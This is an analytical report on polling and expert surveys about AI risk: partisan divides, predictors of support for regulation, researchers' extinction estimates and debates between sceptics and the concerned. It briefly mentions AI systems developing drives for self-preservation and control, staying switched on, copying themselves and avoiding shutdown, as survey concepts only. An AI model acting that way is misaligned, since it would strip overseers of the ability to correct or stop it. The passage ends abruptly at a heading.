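Democrats and Republicans disagree about how serious the risks of AI are, whether it is moving too fast and whom to trust to regulate it, but they mostly agree that safety should come first. In the AP-NORC survey, similar shares of both parties also said that keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation should be high priorities for the government.

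Competition with China helps explain how people can agree on safety but disagree about pace. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Donald Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise the American lead. According to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to consider economic growth and competition with China highly important, while Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm.

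Two voters could therefore be equally afraid of an AI catastrophe but disagree about whether to slow AI development. One may oppose an American slowdown because they fear it would hand the lead to a less careful rival. In a survey with questions only about pace, this voter would appear unworried. Even so, 54% of Republicans say AI is developing too fast, so concern about China has not persuaded most of them that the current pace is right.

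People who say AI is developing "too fast" may not want anyone to intervene. When Quinnipiac University asked what American AI companies should do, 30% of adults wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

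Independent safety standards are more popular still. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet them, even if this slowed development. If a third of adults are Republicans, then even if the 14% who did not support the standards were all Republicans, 58% of Republicans would still be in favour. The parties could therefore differ widely on this question, but a majority of each would support the standards.

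In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Concern has probably risen, but not necessarily by 27 points, because a possible threat to survival is a weaker claim than the end of the human race. Many of the 73% may also have been thinking of people misusing AI. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

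### How well party identifies individuals

Even with a gap of more than 20 points, party is not a good guide to one person's view. Suppose a survey includes equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Guessing that every Democrat and no Republican considers AI's risks very serious would be right for 53% of the Democrats and 71% of the Republicans, or 62% of people overall, compared with 59% for guessing that nobody does.

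Knowing someone's party doesn't improve a guess about their view of the pace of AI development. Most people in both parties say AI is developing too fast, so the best guess about anyone is that they agree, which is right for 65% of people.

Party still helps rank people by how likely they are to hold each view, with an AUC of about 0.62 for both questions. That is lower than the AUC of 0.67 when party predicts confidence in childhood vaccines, or roughly 0.67 when science optimism predicts how people in secular countries evaluate AI.

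In the Wisconsin survey, views of AI's risk to society differed more by age than by party. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57% saw AI as mostly or very risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over, a gap of 13 points. The gap between the parties was 2 points.

### Ideology beside other predictors

Researchers need a regression to find out whether ideology matters after accounting for other characteristics. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in the United States and six other countries in December 2025. The outcome was how strongly respondents agreed "that AI requires regulation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). This measures support for regulation in general. It does not measure whether a person wants AI slowed or expects a catastrophe.

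The study measured perceived risk by asking whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society. People counted as knowledgeable if they answered three factual questions correctly, including one asking them to pick out an AI company. Ideology was measured with three economic questions, on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibility for people's welfare. The table gives the predicted difference in support between people who are alike on the study's other measures. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

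| Comparison | Difference in support | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High rather than low education | +0.66 | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| High rather than low perceived risk | +0.63 | 0.49 to 0.78 |
| High rather than low income | +0.62 | 0.49 to 0.76 |
| Aged 65 and over rather than 18 to 34 | +0.60 | 0.45 to 0.76 |
| High rather than low AI knowledge | +0.26 | 0.17 to 0.35 |
| Left rather than centre | +0.09 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
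| Right rather than centre | −0.04 | −0.18 to 0.09 |

People on the left were about 0.13 points more supportive than people on the right. The difference between people who perceived high risk and those who perceived low risk was almost five times as large. All the predictors together, including country, explained 15% of the variance.

Perceived risk has an advantage in this comparison because it is itself an opinion about AI, and people answered both questions within minutes of each other. Its coefficients are also odd in that people who were neutral about risk supported regulation 0.21 points less than those who saw little risk. One plausible explanation is that some people choose the middle of every scale. They would answer 4 on both risk and regulation, which would pull down the neutral group's average support.

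Controlling for perceived risk may also hide part of ideology's influence. Suppose the share of people who see high risk is 24 percentage points larger on the left than on the right, like YouGov's gap between Democrats and Republicans. That would add 0.24 × 0.63, or 0.15 points, to the left's support for regulation. Adding the direct difference of 0.13 would give 0.28, about the same as the coefficient for knowledge. Ideology would still be a weak predictor, but it would no longer look negligible.

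The result is also weak evidence about the United States in particular, because Americans made up 14% of the sample. If left and right differed by 0.6 points in the United States and not at all elsewhere, the average difference across the sample would be under 0.1. And economic ideology is not the same as party. A Republican who wants higher taxes on the rich could score as left-wing on these questions and still follow Republican leaders on AI.

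Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of proposed AI regulations. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Left-wing and right-wing participants had similar preferences, and those who saw AI as riskier favored safety more strongly. The researchers compare this with nuclear power, where support for regulation also rises with perceived risk. The comparison is about how people form opinions on each technology, and doesn't imply that the same people worry about both.

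A German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), comes to a similar conclusion by another method. It analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people using a Bayesian network, which maps the opinions and characteristics in a survey, with arrows showing which ones help to predict which others directly. The researchers allowed arrows to run from voting intention to opinions about AI but not back, and this builds in the assumption that politics comes first.

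One study reports that voting intention accounts for 13.4% of the variance in whether people wanted legal requirements for AI, and that opinion of the EU's planned AI regulation accounts for 32.9%. Both figures look too high. Support for legal requirements was 94% among left-wing voters, 88% among right-wing voters and 84% among everyone else, and differences that small can't account for 13% of the variance. Applying the study's formula to its published probabilities gives about 2% for voting intention and about 4% for opinion of the EU regulation. The larger figures are probably shares of the variation in the model's predictions, which account for only a small part of the variation in people's answers.

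In the network, voting intention accounted for 0.0% of the variance in fear that AI will become uncontrollable, a fear that 70% of Germans shared at least somewhat. Voting intention was also only weakly related to support for regulation. In both respects, Germany in 2023 was much like the United States before liberals there became more worried.

The website Clearer Thinking measured Americans' worry about AI across 16 concerns. In data that Travis M. dates to October 2025, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. The regression explained only 8% of the variance. Being a woman and being more spiritual were the only notable predictors, and both were weak. Spirituality also predicted scepticism about AI in the Dutch research.

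General trust in science predicts some opinions about AI much better than party does. Eom and colleagues grouped people by how far they trusted science as a source of knowledge, wanted scientists involved in public decisions and believed that science benefits society. They compared those with low, moderate and high scores:

| Opinion | Low trust in science | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be beneficial for society (top two answers) | 18% | 22% | 37% |
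| Support federal funding for AI research | 32% | 45% | 62% |
| AI will be risky for society (top two answers) | 53% | 44% | 48% |

People with high trust in science were twice as likely as those with low trust to expect large benefits from AI, and nearly twice as likely to support federal funding. The party gap was about 2 points on benefits and 10 on funding. But people with high and low trust in science differed by only 5 points on risk, and those with moderate trust were the least worried. The finding that science optimism is a leading predictor of how people evaluate AI therefore doesn't extend to concern about its risks.

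### Is a party divide forming?

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they are more concerned or excited about AI in daily life. Republicans were at first more worried than Democrats. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025, the share had fallen to 50% among Republicans and risen to 51% among Democrats.

Conservatives' concern about AI causing human extinction, by contrast, barely changed between 2023 and 2026, while liberals' rose by 19 points. Republicans may have become more comfortable with AI in daily life without changing their minds about this risk. Democrats were also more concerned than Republicans, by 46% to 37%, when YouGov asked about extinction caused by any technology, not just AI. Part of the liberal shift may reflect a more pessimistic view of technology, or of the future, in general.

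Pew's figures moved by 14 points in about two years. At that rate, Democrats would have been about 10 points more concerned than Republicans by September 2026. YouGov's 24-point gap on serious risks is more than twice as wide. Either the parties moved apart faster in 2026, or partisanship affects answers about "very serious" risks more than answers about daily life. The June 2026 result on losing control, where Republicans were if anything more concerned, fits both explanations, because it came before that September's slowdown debate and because ticking a box on a list doesn't measure how strongly a person feels.

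One possible cause is party leadership. Fortune reports that Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. But in September 2026 many Republicans were unsure about his AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was handling the presidency, while 40% approved of how he was handling AI and 42% weren't sure. Asked what he prioritised in AI, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure.

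Trump's position can influence only people who are aware of it, so if Republicans are following him, those who think he prioritises innovation should be less worried about AI than those who think he prioritises safety or don't know. The pollsters could check this by comparing the groups' answers. A difference would not prove that he influenced them, because Republicans who already favoured fast development might assume that Trump agreed with them. But if he is influencing opinion, the party gap could grow considerably as more Republicans learn where he stands.

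Democrats' growing worry may also concern the people in charge more than the technology. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States. A Democrat could reasonably see AI as riskier under an administration they expect to regulate it badly. If this explains the worry, the party gap should narrow or reverse when a Democrat becomes president, even if nobody's view of AI's abilities has changed.

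An experiment could distinguish party cues from these other causes. Researchers would show everyone the same policy, such as safety tests before a company releases a model, and randomly attribute it to Democratic leaders, Republican leaders or nobody. Any difference in support between the versions would come from the label. Lundgren and Tallberg's design would suit this well, because researchers could add the sponsor as a fourth feature of each proposal. A simpler design with one policy per person would need about 1,600 Republicans for each version to detect a 5-point shift among them, more than a poll of 2,500 adults would normally include.

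The November 2026 midterm campaign gave politicians more reason to take sides on AI. *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, and Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy said independents were siding with Democrats on AI. AI data centres also became an issue in major races.

Yet neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. Among Republicans, 13% preferred the Democrats. When the AP-NORC survey offered the option of trusting neither party, 39% of adults chose it, 23% chose Democrats and 21% chose Republicans. AI is unlike issues on which each party's voters have a settled position to defend. It could quickly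 become partisan if Congress takes up AI laws, as the HPV vaccine did when it reached state legislatures.

If the parties divide further, party will begin to link people's views of AI with their views of earlier technologies, though not always in the direction the old accusation implies. Among Democrats and Republicans, identifying as a Democrat correlates at about 0.24 with calling AI's risks very serious. Pew's 2025 figures give correlations of about 0.33 with confidence in childhood vaccines and −0.17 with support for new nuclear plants. If party were the only connection, calling AI's risks very serious would correlate at about 0.08 (0.24 × 0.33) with confidence in vaccines and 0.04 (0.24 × 0.17) with not supporting new nuclear plants. People who distrust vaccines would then be slightly less likely than average to be alarmed about AI, and people who oppose reactors slightly more likely.

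## Whether technical expertise predicts views of AI risk

Most people who answer opinion polls have never trained an AI model, and they may rely on their party or their general view of science because they have little else to base an opinion on. AI researchers have much more, and their views differ from the public's, although they aren't always less worried. They also disagree enormously among themselves, which suggests that *technical expertise*, meaning training or work in the field, doesn't alone decide what people think.

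### Experts and the public

Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts, whom it found by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024 and contacting those who lived in the United States. Nobody has reliable figures on who works in AI, so Pew could not weight the answers to match the profession, and the results describe only the experts who replied.

| Opinion, 2024 | AI experts | US adults |
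|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
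| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | about 60% |

The experts liked AI much more than the public did and worried less about jobs, but they were just as concerned about bias and false information.

The experts were more positive than the public about AI's effect on the country partly because most of them were men. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect, which, given the experts' overall result, implies that about three-quarters were men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% of the experts would have been positive, so the gender imbalance accounts for roughly 6 points of the 39-point gap with the public.

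Experts' views also differed by employer. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Scientists' views of nuclear waste had differed by employer in much the same way.

These gaps are large, but expertise explains almost none of the disagreement among Americans because so few of them are experts. If one adult in a thousand worked in AI, the 36-point gap would account for about 0.05% of the variance in concern.

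Experts can also be more pessimistic than the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for the chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among AI experts, 35% among the public, and 70% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of predicting events. Since the superforecasters were not AI specialists, technical knowledge is probably not the main reason for the higher figures. People who forecast regularly may be readier to believe that an event with such a low threshold will happen within 24 years.

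Experts and the public may want different policies even when they make similar forecasts. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI that could feel and perceive. Both groups thought it unlikely that such systems existed yet, and their forecasts of when one would exist did not differ significantly. But the public was more likely than the researchers to agree that developers should never choose to build one (41% vs. 17%) and to support immediate regulation (66% vs. 41%).

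Part of the reason may be that 59% of the public, compared with 46% of researchers, thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without feelings. Researchers also have more to lose from a ban because it could stop their work. This survey covered one hypothetical kind of AI, so its results may not apply to regulation in general, on which Pew found that experts and the public had similar views.

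### How far researchers disagree

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published survey of AI researchers' views on extinction risk. In October 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 took part. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 she still described those results as "coming soon".

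In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), each participant received one of several randomly assigned questions about extinction, and 1,321 participants estimated the probability that further progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The less worried half averaged at most 5%, so the more worried half averaged at least 27%.

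The answers varied with the wording of the question. The median estimate was 5% for most versions and 10% for one. The share of AI researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, so whether they were a minority or a majority depended on the version used.

Questions about timing produced even larger differences. Researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task gave a date 17 years away on average. Those asked for the probability by fixed years put the milestone 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the expected date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Answers that depend this much on phrasing are noisy measures of belief, and noise weakens any correlation between expertise and concern.

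The survey also shows why a researcher's overall view of AI is a poor guide to their concern about catastrophe. Of the participants, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. About a third of all participants therefore expected AI to turn out well but saw a substantial risk of catastrophe.

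Few of the characteristics AI Impacts describes clearly separated worried researchers from unworried ones. Researchers with a first degree from Asia gave higher median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment and expected advanced AI sooner. Industry and academic researchers both gave median estimates of at least 5%. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

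Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that the headline figure was not due to AI safety enthusiasts answering in large numbers. It is weaker evidence that thinking about the subject makes no difference, because two groups could have the same median even if one had many more people with very high estimates. So many people answered 5% that the 45th percentile was also 5%, which makes the median less sensitive to differences between groups.

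Experts' views of AI risk may depend more on how fast they expect AI to progress than on any of these characteristics. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid.

Experts are not especially good at predicting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI systems to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems. If experts often underestimate progress, they may also be underestimating the risks they associate with fast progress.

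### Does knowing more about AI safety make experts worry?

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are both well-known AI researchers, but LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe close to zero and Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning to find out why experts differ so much. The 111 who took part rated how familiar they were with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

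Opinions fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted human-level AI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

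These clusters show which *statements* go together, not that the experts themselves divide into two camps. Field linked two statements if they correlated at 0.25 or more. At a correlation of 0.25, only 58% of people fall on the same side of the median for both. Many experts must have held a mixture of views. Although 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

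Participants who were more familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned about AI risk. One of the four ideas was *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of participants knew it well or fairly well. Those more familiar with it tended to believe less strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Another idea was *scalable oversight*, the supervision of systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

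Field describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong, but a correlation of −0.23 explains only about 5% of the variance. With 111 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40. Familiarity with ordinary machine learning did not have the same association with concern, and if anything, the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The survey's safety researchers are a clear example. Most came from a single fellowship programme, and the group's published averages are all exact sevenths, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. On a five-point scale, they averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated,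 while academics averaged 3.27.

Even a small group of safety researchers can have a large effect on a correlation. The published averages imply that being a safety researcher correlated at about −0.4 with calling the risks overstated. If safety researchers also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3, being a safety researcher would correlate at about 0.43 with familiarity. The product of these two correlations is −0.17, so the safety researchers could account for about three-quarters of the reported link even if familiarity had no relation to concern among the other experts. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

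Self-selection can produce large differences. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a self-selected audience at Harvard put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average before the event, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The surveys were more than two years apart and differed slightly in wording and answer format, but the people who came were probably already much more worried than average.

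Selection could also work in the opposite direction in ordinary AI jobs. Someone who believes that AI is likely to end in disaster may refuse to help build it, or leave to work on safety, which would leave the remaining engineers less worried on average. Engineers and safety researchers could therefore hold very different views even if nobody's work had changed their mind.

To test whether information causes concern, Field randomly assigned survey participants one of four short texts, three of which warned about AI or other technologies. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against an effect of knowledge, because only about 22 people completed the survey for each text, and reading one extract teaches far less than years of technical work.

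The familiarity scores were also self-ratings, so they measure what people think they know, as in the GM food surveys. A short test of the arguments for and against AI risk would better distinguish knowledge from interest. If knowledge matters, sceptics who can explain instrumental convergence correctly should be more concerned than those who can't.

People also disagree about who counts as an expert on AI risk. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* quotes Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, as saying that no field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. Machine learning engineers know how today's systems work, while safety researchers have spent more time on how future ones might fail. Each group can therefore deny that the other is expert, much as participants in the nuclear waste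 experiment did with a professor who disagreed with them.

### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should narrow their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this with 22 people in April and May 2023 and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the team expected their estimates to exceed 10%.

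Participants debated on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median forecasts. An "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

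| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: initial estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100: final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
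| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups' estimates barely changed, and argument doesn't explain all of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited new attention to AI risk from governments and the public. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

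They agreed that powerful AI was coming but disagreed about how soon it would surpass people at everything that matters, how likely it was to develop goals that would lead it to kill people, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. Their estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were fairly close, so much of the dispute was about timing. Some of the "sceptics" considered their own estimates worryingly high.

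Few events before 2030 would settle the disagreement. One of the questions that would narrow it most was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents, mostly because concerned participants would become less worried if evaluators found no such abilities.

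The groups also reasoned differently about the future in general. Sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Many thought humanity would go extinct only if every step in a chain of events went wrong. Concerned participants often thought humanity would survive only if every step went right, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species.

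An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. If extinction requires five independent steps, each with a 25% chance, the risk is 0.25⁵, or 0.1%. If survival instead requires five independent safeguards, each with a 95% chance of holding, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Neither probability looks unreasonable on its own, yet the results are close to the two groups' initial medians.

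The "fundamental worldview disagreements" that Rosenberg and colleagues describe are differences in beliefs about evidence and how fast the world changes. The study did not measure cultural worldview, so it can't show whether the sceptics were more individualistic or hierarchical than their opponents.

Sceptics cited earlier technologies as evidence, including the "Y2K" computer bug of 2000, which caused far less damage than many people had feared, and the slow spread of other inventions. People's beliefs about what happened after earlier warnings may therefore predict their view of AI risk better than whether they like nuclear power or GM food. A person can approve of nuclear reactors and still believe that they were safe only because engineers and regulators took the dangers seriously.

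Trust also divided along group lines. For the median sceptic, the most informative crux was whether other superforecasters would become more worried about AI. Learning that leading safety researchers had halved their risk estimates would be highly informative to the concerned group but uninformative to the median sceptic. The study's researchers think that participants mostly treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, rather than just conforming.

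None of this measures how strongly expertise predicts concern, because the team chose participants for their opposing views, and nearly all the superforecasters were on one side. An earlier tournament, in 2022, provides better evidence. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats, although the difference was greatest for AI, so part of the gap may come from a general tendency among experts to see catastrophic risks as more likely. In 2026, superforecasters gave the higher estimate for a much smaller disaster, one causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so which group looks more worried depends on the size of the harm.

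### What a fair contest would need

None of these studies reports a comparison of expertise and cultural worldview as predictors of views on AI risk. That would require measuring both in the same people and asking everyone the same questions about catastrophe, pace and regulation. The 2021 survey of the public and AI students came close because it measured values in both groups, but it did not ask about catastrophe and had too few students for its full model.

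Choosing a sample to compare expertise and values as predictors of concern about AI would be difficult. A poll of the public includes hardly any experts, which makes expertise look useless as a predictor. If AI researchers have similar values, surveying only them makes values look less predictive than they are. Suppose worldview correlates at 0.3 with concern among the public, but researchers' worldview scores vary only half as much. The same underlying relationship would then produce a correlation of about 0.16 among researchers. A fair comparison therefore needs many experts and many other people of similar age, gender and education, with a wide range of values in both groups.

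Researchers should measure worldview and expertise equally well. If they score worldview with twelve questions and expertise with one self-rating, worldview will have an advantage only because it was measured better. The measure of expertise should include a person's job, their training and a test of what they know, with safety research and machine learning scored separately. They should also check whether worldview matters more among experts, since the best-informed members of opposing groups disagreed most about climate change.

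Only a study that follows people over time could separate learning from selection. It would record students' values, views of earlier technologies and concern about AI before they chose a specialism, then ask again several years into their careers. If future safety researchers were already unusually worried as students, selection would explain much of the gap. If their concern grew after they entered the field, but did not grow among similar students who went into other jobs, their work probably had an effect.

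A cheaper first step would be to add a dozen worldview statements and a few questions about nuclear power, GM food and vaccines to the next survey by Grace and colleagues. If 1,321 people responded, as many as answered one of their earlier questions about extinction, a correlation would have a margin of error of only about 0.05.

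## Supporters of earlier technologies who want AI slowed

Some people who want more nuclear reactors, eat GM food and vaccinate their children also want AI development slowed. The accusation that people who worry about AI fear every new technology is wrong about this group. It could still be right about nearly everyone it targets if the group is small, but the larger the group is, the more people it misdescribes, even if attitudes to old and new technologies are correlated.

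### How many there are

There is little direct evidence about this group. Its best-known members come from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which have debated catastrophic AI risk for years, but the evidence that they like other technologies comes mostly from their own statements. One reader of *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, replied that they and many of their friends "very much welcome new technologies in general" but thought superhuman AI could well end the human race.

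In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asked his social media followers whether a technology too dangerous for everyone to use freely should be delayed by ten years or monopolised by one party. Those who voted overwhelmingly preferred the delay. His followers probably like technology more than most people do, but the voters were self-selected and could not choose unrestricted development.

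National polls can set a lower limit on the size of this group, even though they surveyed different people. In Pew Research Center's 2025 poll, 59% of Americans favoured more nuclear plants, and in Quinnipiac University's 2026 poll, 77% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. Even if all of the remaining 23% in the AI poll supported nuclear power, 36% of adults would still hold both opinions. The table shows the same calculation for Gallup's 2026 figure on childhood vaccination and Pew's 2016 figure on GM food.

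| Opinions held together | Smallest possible share of adults | Share if the opinions are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Favour more nuclear plants; want AI slowed or stopped | 36% | 45% |
| The same, and call childhood vaccination extremely or very important | 8% | 33% |
| The same, and think GM food is no worse for health than other food | 0% | 19% |

If nuclear opinion did not change much between the two polls, at least 61% of the people who favour more reactors also want AI slowed or stopped (36 ÷ 59). About 64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast, and using that figure instead lowers the minimum to 39% of nuclear supporters, or 23% of all adults. Many of these people may be worried about jobs or scams, so the figures don't show how many nuclear supporters fear a catastrophe.

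Attitudes toward nuclear power and AI can be correlated even if most nuclear supporters want AI slowed. Suppose 70% of nuclear supporters and 87% of everyone else want AI slowed, which gives the national total of 77%. The correlation between not supporting nuclear power and wanting AI slowed would then be 0.20.

### Fear of AI as a repeat of old mistakes

Accelerationists, who want technology to advance faster, think these supporters can't justify making an exception for AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues that technology ended hunger, darkness and cold, and that more of it can solve any material problem. His main example of the harm done by holding technology back is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, roughly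 the idea that society should hold back a new technology until someone shows it is safe. He says people invented the principle to stop civilian nuclear power, and calls the result perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

He places AI in the same history by listing "existential risk" with "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the many names for what he sees as a single six-decade campaign against technology. He expects AI to prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, so he concludes that any slowdown will cause deaths, and his manifesto calls preventing life-saving AI "a form of murder".

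Critics have attacked both Andreessen's history of nuclear power and his comparison of it with AI. The economist John Quiggin (2023) thinks Andreessen chose the wrong example. New reactors have barely kept pace with closures, while the world now adds around 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as the total capacity of its nuclear plants. Reactors run for far more hours than solar panels, so comparing capacity overstates solar power's relative output, but it does show that a society can neglect one technology and still embrace a rival.

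Slow Boring's *The techno-optimist's fallacy* accepts much more of the history. It blames activists in the 1970s for regulatory burdens that made nuclear power uneconomic, but rejects sweeping claims about technology as a whole. Someone who takes this view can regret the reactors that were never built as much as Andreessen does and still judge AI separately.

Hanson makes a more general argument in his Overcoming Bias post. He says cultures change about as fast as technology and the economy do, and he expects this change to become more than 50 times faster within the next century or so. People alive today may therefore have to live alongside more powerful descendants with very different values. He considers those descendants "unaligned", the word AI researchers use for systems whose goals differ from what people want. He therefore sees the worry about AI as close to a worry about the future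 in general, but with machines in place of children and an implausibly sudden transition.

He thinks most people would have voted against most of history's changes if they had seen them coming. In his account, the public had an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear-powered future fifty years ago and rejected it. Chatbots have now given people a similar glimpse of a future full of AI.

Hanson reports that most of his respondents worry much more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans, because they expect future humans to share more of their values. He says they can't explain why they expect this. One possible reason is that future children, unlike AI systems, will still have human brains and grow up among people. Hanson points out that these respondents must also believe human descendants are far less likely than AI to kill earlier generations, and he asks how sure they are of that.

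His explanation of the fear varies. In the blog post, he says people become afraid when they see the future clearly. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes it partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to a fear of change that ignorance about future AI makes worse. Both explanations could be true if chatbots convinced people that a huge change was coming without showing them what it would be like. But a theory in which both clarity and ignorance cause fear is hard to disprove.

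Its implication for individuals is easier to test, since people who are uneasy about change in general should be wary of both reactors and AI. The 2021 survey on AI and five other technologies partly supports this, because techno-skeptics were less favourable to AI, but it had no questions about catastrophe. Even if a fear of change causes someone's worry about AI, the worry may still be correct.

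### Replies from people who like technology

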